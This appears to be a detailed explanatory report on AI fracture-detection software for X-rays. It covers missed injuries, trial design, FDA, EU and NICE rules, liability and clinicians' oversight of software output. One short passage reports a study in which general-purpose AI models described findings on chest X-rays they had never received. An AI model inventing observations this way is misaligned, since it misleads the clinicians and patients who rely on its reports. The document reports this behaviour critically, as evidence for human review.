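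High negative predictive values can hide missed cases. In one emergency department in the systematic review, 99.7% of the chest X-rays that the AI read as negative had no collapsed lung. But only four of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the AI missed one of them. The review concludes that a negative AI result by itself can't exclude an important finding.

An English hospital trust reminded NICE that some X-rays taken in emergency departments show tumours. A radiologist looking for a fracture may notice a tumour, but fracture software with no output for tumours will clear the X-ray if it finds nothing else wrong.

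Errors are harder to discover when no clinician reads the image. A hospital could have radiologists check a random sample of the cleared X-rays. At the error rate in the trauma preprint, a sample of 100 would contain two or three missed injuries. But if the software wrongly clears a particular rare injury once in every 10,000 cleared patients, radiologists would have to check about 30,000 patients' X-rays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Monitoring the software's scores wouldn't reveal these errors either, because it gives these images scores similar to those of normal ones.

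Futurism describes a Stanford study in which general-purpose models answered questions about chest X-rays they had never received and described findings as if they had seen them. A radiologist would notice the missing image, but an automatic report might go out anyway.

Sorting the worklist, as SimonMed does, may get fractures reported sooner while radiologists still read every X-ray. But it doesn't reduce the number of X-rays to read, so it can't solve a severe shortage of readers. Autonomous reading also raises the question of who is liable for a missed fracture on an image that no clinician saw.

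### What a trial would have to measure

The trauma preprint scored archived images, so it couldn't show what happened to patients. A British trial, SAMURAI-Fracture, will come closer to measuring that. Its main outcome is the share of patients who have unnecessary contact with the health service because of a missed fracture or a false alarm, according to ISRCTN's *Systematic Assessment of the Medical Utility of Radiology Artificial Intelligence (SAMURAI)*. British rules require a person to interpret the X-rays, so the trial can't test autonomous clearing, but the same outcome would suit a trial that did.

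Such a trial would have to randomly assign patients to one of two complete routes through the hospital, one with autonomous clearing and one without. It should count the injuries clinicians miss as well as those the software clears. Clinicians might also perform differently on the images left to them. In the trauma preprint, 35% of all examinations showed an injury, compared with 47% of those left to a clinician. Clinicians might become more alert, or a day of difficult cases might tire them.

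Patients the model clears need an independent check, because an unnoticed fracture would otherwise count as a success. Radiologists could read the cleared X-rays later, and patients whose pain continued could have a CT or MRI scan. The trial would then need to record how long treatment was delayed, whether anyone needed an operation that earlier treatment would have avoided, and whether anyone permanently lost movement.

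These checks prevent some of the harm the trial is meant to measure, because once a radiologist finds a missed fracture, the hospital has to tell the patient. The Danish researchers suggested starting with a period in which the software issues reports but radiologists still review them. That would show how many images the software wrongly clears, at little risk to patients, but it would give only a limited idea of the harm those errors would cause if nobody reviewed the images.

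The trial would also have to be large. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared patients comes to serious harm, it would need about 3,000 cleared patients, none of them seriously harmed. If the software clears 27.6% of examinations, the trial would have to enroll about 11,000 people. An injury that affects one in 1,000 of them would appear about 11 times. Even if the software cleared none of those 11, it could still clear up to 24% of such injuries in the long run. Researchers would have to test it separately on archived X-rays of that injury from many hospitals before anyone relied on it to rule out that injury.

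## Rules and working arrangements that keep a clinician responsible

Regulators authorise a reading model for an intended use, which specifies the patients, body parts, findings and users. All fracture tools seem to require a clinician, but their other limits vary between products and countries. Some of the patients whose X-rays are hardest to read fall outside those limits.

### What the American clearances cover

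In March 2023, the FDA cleared the version of BoneView described here. In May 2026, it cleared a new version of Rayvolve that also covers the ribs and spine (FDA, 2026).

| | BoneView | Rayvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Any clinician with authority to diagnose fractures | Radiologists and emergency physicians |
| Shoulder, arm, hand, knee, lower leg and foot | From age 2 | From age 2 |
| Hip, pelvis and ribs | Over 21 only | From age 2 |
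| Spine | Over 21 only, without the neck | From age 2 |
| Thigh bone | Over 21 only | Not listed |
| Findings | Fractures | Fractures, some dislocations and fluid in some joints |

Children with brittle bones often break the middle of the thigh bone, and neither clearance covers X-rays of that area. Rayvolve's list includes hip and knee X-rays, but these show only the ends of the bone. It covers dislocations on elbow images but not on forearm images, which could matter for children with a Monteggia injury.

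If BoneView detects that an image is outside its indications, it returns "not available" or prints a caution below the image. This may catch an X-ray of the wrong body part, but the FDA file describes no check for bone disease. AZmed, which makes Rayvolve, tells users to rely on their own diagnosis if the software marks something in a body part outside its list. American law generally lets doctors use a cleared device on other patients, but the testing behind the clearance doesn't cover those patients. The safest course is to read their X-rays as if the software had not run.

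A tool can also perform unevenly within its limits. In the test that supported BoneView's clearance for children, it detected 36 of 43 knee fractures, but only 20 if dotted boxes are not counted. The upper arm results come from just 24 examinations with a fracture and 12 without. Gleamer did not run a new study of clinicians reading children's X-rays. It relied on its earlier reader study, in which every patient was at least 21 and clinicians' sensitivity rose from 64.8% to 75.2% with the software. Gleamer argued that the result also applied to children because the algorithm was the same, but children's growing bones can confuse the clinician as well as the software.

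Federal rules for these devices, reproduced in Innolitics' *BoneView*, require makers to show that the device improves its intended users' readings. The test set must include enough cases from important groups to give a confidence interval for each. The label must describe the intended patients and warn of situations in which the device may fail, including for any particular groups. But BoneView's public summary reports results by body part, so a hospital can't use it to find out how often the software misses avulsions or fractures in diseased bone.

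The FDA does not appear to have cleared any general-purpose chatbot to read X-rays. A doctor who uses one for this has no authorised list of the patients and body parts it can be used for, and no required test results to consult.

### European device classes

The European Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For classes IIa and above, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before the maker can sell it.

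NICE's *The technologies* lists BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and Milvue's TechCare Alert in class IIa and Qure.ai's qMSK in class IIb. All five are used to find fractures on X-rays of the limbs and ribs, so no obvious difference in the task explains the difference in class. A missed hip fracture can lead to a bigger operation, which is an argument for putting all five in IIb. The class doesn't show how accurate a tool is. It may change, because a European Commission proposal from December 2025 would lower the risk class of some software, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

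Age limits also differ between jurisdictions. Rayvolve has no lower age limit in Europe, but in the United States its intended use starts at age two. A baby could therefore be within the intended use in Europe and outside it in the United States, even though the evidence is the same.

### What NICE allows in English urgent care

In January 2025, NICE allowed the English health service to use four fracture tools in urgent care for two years while their makers collected more evidence. It limited another tool, qMSK, to research because it found no study comparing clinicians' readings with and without the tool. NICE (2025) has since renumbered the guidance from HTE20 to HTG739 without changing its recommendations.

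NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) gives these results from the main studies:

| Tool | Readers | Sensitivity without the tool | Sensitivity with it | Reduction in missed fractures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% | 33% |
| RBfracture | Emergency staff | 74% | 83% | 35% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency staff | 79% | 94% | 71% |
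| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. NICE describes the gain with TechCare Alert as much smaller than the others, which is true in percentage points. But the radiologists in that study had few misses to correct, and the share of misses they avoided was similar to the shares for BoneView and RBfracture. Each row comes from a different study, so Rayvolve's lead is not reliable evidence that it is the best tool. In another study, Rayvolve's specificity was only 67% to 75%, which AZmed blamed on an outdated version of the software.

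None of the 16 studies took place in British urgent care, and most were retrospective. NICE's clinical experts thought the unaided readers did worse than clinicians would in practice, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. In some studies, the software's own output helped set the reference standard.

NICE still wants evidence on accuracy in urgent care and in different groups of patients, on software failures, and on whether the tools change referrals or treatment. It also wants to know if clinicians who use them overlook other conditions, such as tumours. The makers must collect the data, and NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* names well-conducted randomised trials as the preferred source where they can answer the question. The two years, counted from publication, end in January 2027. NICE will then decide whether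 the tools can become routine.

The guidance warns that evidence is limited in children, older people and anyone with a condition that affects the bones. The conditions it lists include brittle bone disease, Paget's disease, cancer that has spread to bone, osteoporosis and osteoarthritis. The last two are so common in older people that the warning covers a large share of all patients with fractures.

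#### The specialist report as a safety net

NICE rated the clinical risk as low, partly because a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer later writes a definitive report on every X-ray. That reader can find a fracture that both the emergency clinician and the software missed. But NICE's experts said these reports can take days or even weeks. After two weeks, a broken wrist may have started to heal in the wrong position and need a different operation, so a late report may correct the diagnosis without preventing the harm.

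NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care* does not assess use of the software by itself. It records that when the Royal Osteoporosis Society cited research in which standalone software marked more non-existent fractures than people did, NICE replied that such use was outside its scope. A hospital therefore can't cite the guidance to support letting the software clear patients, and British radiation rules forbid that anyway.

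To limit over-reliance, NICE suggests that clinicians read the X-ray before they look at the software's output. The Royal Osteoporosis Society objected that this calls the software's value into question. But the Leipzig residents made a diagnosis first and still detected more fractures after seeing the output, which suggests that the software remains useful when clinicians read first. However, reading first removes most of the chance to save time.

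### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts more explicit duties on makers and hospitals. It classifies an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, and this includes fracture tools in classes IIa and IIb.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

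These duties do not yet apply to fracture tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed several parts of the Act:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems that the Act lists by purpose | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by European safety law | 2 August 2028 |

The second date applies to most AI medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a law firm's briefing.

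The duties may change again before then. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different section of the Act's annex. The high-risk requirements would then apply to these devices only if the Commission adopted a further measure (Simmons & Simmons, *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*). The July regulation did not move them (Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*).

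On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate device law. It asked the Commission to propose rules tailored to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position, so hospitals don't yet know what their duties will be in 2028.

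### State laws and professional bodies

American states have mostly regulated how doctors and insurers use AI and left device approval to the FDA. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic creates with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law would not cover a box that AI draws on an X-ray for only the doctor to see, but an AI-written message telling the patient that the X-ray was clear would need the notice if no licensed professional had reviewed it.

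Another California law, SB 1120, requires a licensed professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The law could matter if an insurer's software refused to cover an MRI because the X-ray had looked normal. A Texas law, SB 1188, deals more directly with diagnosis. Since September 2025, it has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it.

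Professional bodies have mostly supported AI as an aid, with conditions. In 2024, radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand jointly advised hospitals to evaluate tools before buying them and monitor them afterwards. The Royal Osteoporosis Society told NICE that a radiologist or reporting radiographer should still review every X-ray.

The British Society and College of Radiographers asked for the software's weak areas to be identified and widely publicised. One of its members compared the tools' accuracy of around 90% with an audit of 37,000 reports written by specially trained radiographers, which found a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%. The comparison is probably unfair, because the software is meant to help emergency staff, who have less training in reading X-rays. An audit may also count a report as correct if a second reader agrees with it,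 even when both missed a fracture that CT would show.

The 2026 review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* supports using the software as a second reader, with more caution for the spine and ribs. This is more useful than a general instruction to keep a human involved, because the need for a careful human reading depends on the injury.

### Who answers for a missed fracture

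In Britain and the United States, a patient who sues a clinician usually has to show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused harm. Missing a fracture is not necessarily negligent. Missing a faint crack that most competent doctors would also miss is less likely to be negligent than ignoring an obvious break because the software had not marked it.

Under the NICE guidance, clinicians remain individually responsible for their decisions, and hospitals should have arrangements for authorising and monitoring new devices. A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failings, such as using a tool on infants outside its age limit or leaving a junior doctor to rely on it with no senior colleague to call.

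Makers try to keep responsibility with the user. AZmed, for example, warns Rayvolve users that only their own diagnosis is valid for the patient. Such a warning can help a maker defend itself, but may not protect it if the software was defective.

US patients can probably sue the makers of fracture tools more easily than the makers of devices that went through the FDA's stricter premarket approval, based on two Supreme Court decisions about other devices. BoneView and Rayvolve were cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient bring state-law claims against the maker of a device cleared this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked such claims over a device that had premarket approval.

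In the European Union, a new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, an injured patient can seek compensation for defective software without proving that the maker was negligent, but must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Proving a defect may be difficult when a tool misses a rare fracture, because a tool with a sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss some fractures.

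No published court ruling seems to have decided who is liable when a clinician and a fracture tool miss the same injury, but there is some evidence on how jurors might react. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if AI had detected the abnormality than if AI had missed it too.

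Reactions like these could make doctors reluctant to overrule a box drawn by the AI. They might order unnecessary scans, especially for patients with old fractures, whom some tools wrongly flag most of the time. A short note such as "old fracture, no pain at the marked site" would show that the doctor considered the output and had a reason to reject it.

### One patient, from arrival to audit

In a hypothetical case, a 76-year-old woman with osteoporosis falls at home and can't put weight on her right leg. Her hospital uses BoneView under its US clearance.

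The radiographer first checks that the software covers this X-ray. BoneView's clearance includes adult hips, but only frontal and frog-leg side views. The frog-leg view requires the patient to bend the hip and turn it outwards, so radiographers who suspect a fracture usually take a different side view, which the clearance doesn't list. Only the frontal image is clearly covered. The woman's osteoporosis doesn't rule out using the software, but the doctor should know that evidence for such patients is limited.

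The emergency doctor examines the woman, looks at both images, and records "no fracture seen, unsure" before opening the software's output. This keeps the doctor's own judgement on record, so the output's effect on it can be measured later.

**Output and disagreement.** BoneView marks nothing, so it agrees with the doctor. If it had disagreed, the doctor would have needed to know what to do. NICE asks hospitals for a clear local rule but doesn't supply one. A reasonable version would be:

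| Doctor's first reading | Software | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | No box | Treat as a fracture unless a senior reader or a scan rules it out |
| No fracture | Box | Look again and examine the marked site, then ask a senior reader if doubt remains |
| No fracture | No box | Decide about a scan from the symptoms and examination |
| Any | Not available or out of scope | Follow the hospital's usual procedure without the software |

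The first two rows differ because a doctor who drops a finding takes a bigger risk than one who looks again. Radiologists who followed the software on children with brittle bones were wrong far more often when they deleted a mark than when they added one. Requiring a second opinion before a doctor drops a suspected fracture is a sensible precaution for other patients too.

The hospital also has to decide which boxes count. These figures apply the overall results for adults in BoneView's FDA file to 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a fracture:

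| | All boxes | Solid boxes only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fracture and a box | 186 | 168 |
| Patients without a fracture but with a box | 151 | 54 |

If doctors ignored dotted boxes, they would avoid checking 97 false alarms but lose the software's help with 17 or 18 fractures. A hospital could decide whether to ignore them separately for each body part, since dotted boxes matter much more at the elbow than at the wrist.

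**Escalation.** The woman still can't stand. Under the hospital's rule, anyone with strong signs of a hip fracture and a normal X-ray gets a CT or MRI scan, whatever the software shows, so no one may cancel hers because the software drew no box. An MRI shows a crack across the neck of the thigh bone, and she has an operation before the pieces move apart.

The rule should also cover patients who go home. Someone with wrist pain and a normal X-ray needs clear advice on when to return, and persistent pain should lead to another examination and possibly a scan. Otherwise, a clinic might repeat the X-ray and wrongly treat a second result with no fracture marked as independent evidence, when the same fracture may be equally hard for the software to detect both times.

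A radiologist reviews the X-ray and the MRI scan and signs the final report. Ideally, the radiologist also reads the X-ray before seeing BoneView's output. Otherwise the software's mistakes can influence both doctors, which makes the second reading a weaker check.

The hospital records that the doctor and the software both missed a nondisplaced femoral neck fracture. An audit limited to cases where the two disagreed would leave this one out. To find such cases, the hospital has to link the original X-ray to later scans, return visits and final diagnoses.

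Each entry should include the body part, type of fracture, patient's age, relevant bone disease, X-ray view and software version. The version matters because results for an old algorithm may not apply to its replacement. AZmed asks users to report any significant change in Rayvolve's performance, and a hospital can notice such a change only if it has been measuring performance.

Hospitals would need to combine their records to estimate how often the software misses rare types of fracture, but even one serious miss deserves a review. If the software fails on several fractures of the same kind, a hospital can warn its staff or stop using it for that body part before a precise miss rate is available.

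A consultant radiographer described a simpler audit in NICE's consultation. In a trial of just over a year, a hospital found about 15% false alarms, especially on hips and in children, and about 5% misses. Staff judged the tool safe but of limited use, and the emergency department decided not to keep it, partly because specialists already reported every X-ray by the next day. The radiographer didn't break down the misses by type of fracture, so the tool could still be seriously weak on some types.

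### When oversight exists only on paper

A hospital's policy can include all of these steps, and a tired doctor may still accept whatever the software shows. Whether the doctor can overrule it in practice depends on time, skill and authority.

Time is the easiest to estimate. If each of the 151 false alarms in the example takes two minutes to check, doctors need about five extra hours per 1,000 patients. Some cases will also need another scan or a call to a senior colleague. NICE found that the software changed reading times by only a few seconds in studies, but the readers in those studies mostly looked at X-rays without examining patients or resolving disagreements. A hospital that introduces the tool to save time but relies on staff to check every result carefully may not have planned for that work.

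A clinician's ability to catch the software's errors depends partly on equipment and training. One health service employee told NICE that the local emergency department had no screens of diagnostic quality and offered very little training in reading X-rays. A clinician there could hardly be expected to reject a wrong output about a faint fracture. The software might help most in such a department, but its errors would also be hardest to notice there. For injuries that staff rarely see, quick access to a specialist is probably more useful than a reminder to be careful.

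A clinician who notices a problem needs the authority to act on it. A junior doctor may suspect a hip fracture despite a negative result but need a senior's permission to order an MRI scan at night. If nobody answers the phone, the patient may go home. The hospital could let the junior doctor keep the patient in until someone reviews the case. A radiologist's later signature, as at the Norwegian hospitals, would not stop the patient from going home.

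#### Measuring whether clinicians overrule errors

Because doctors record a reading before they see the software's output, a hospital can test whether they use their own judgement. Suppose an audit finds 200 cases in which the doctor's first reading and the software disagreed and later evidence established the right answer. The doctor was right in 100 of them, and the software was right in the other 100.

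| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors switched when the software was right | 80 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Doctors switched when the software was wrong | 10 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Correct final answers | 170 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Doctors in department A can usually tell when to accept the software's answer. Doctors in department B switch to its answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, so their review adds nothing in these cases, even though a doctor signs every report. The first-year residents in the knee MRI study came close to department B's pattern on the conditions where the model was weak.

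The rate of overruling would be misleading by itself, because a department that rejects half of all outputs may be rejecting the correct ones, and one that rejects few may have an accurate tool. The hospital also has to include patients who never had a scan, for example by checking their later visits, because doctors are more likely to order a scan when they already doubt the result.

The measure has other weaknesses. Doctors who know that the software will check their work may make a careless first reading. Rare injuries will produce few disagreements, so the overall result could look good even if doctors defer to the software on the injuries it handles worst. Hospitals could test for this deference in training sessions using archived X-rays of rare fractures, some with the box removed and some with a box in the wrong place.

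They could also schedule regular sessions without the software to check whether staff are losing the ability to read X-rays unaided. Staff will need that ability whenever the system fails or a patient falls outside its intended use.
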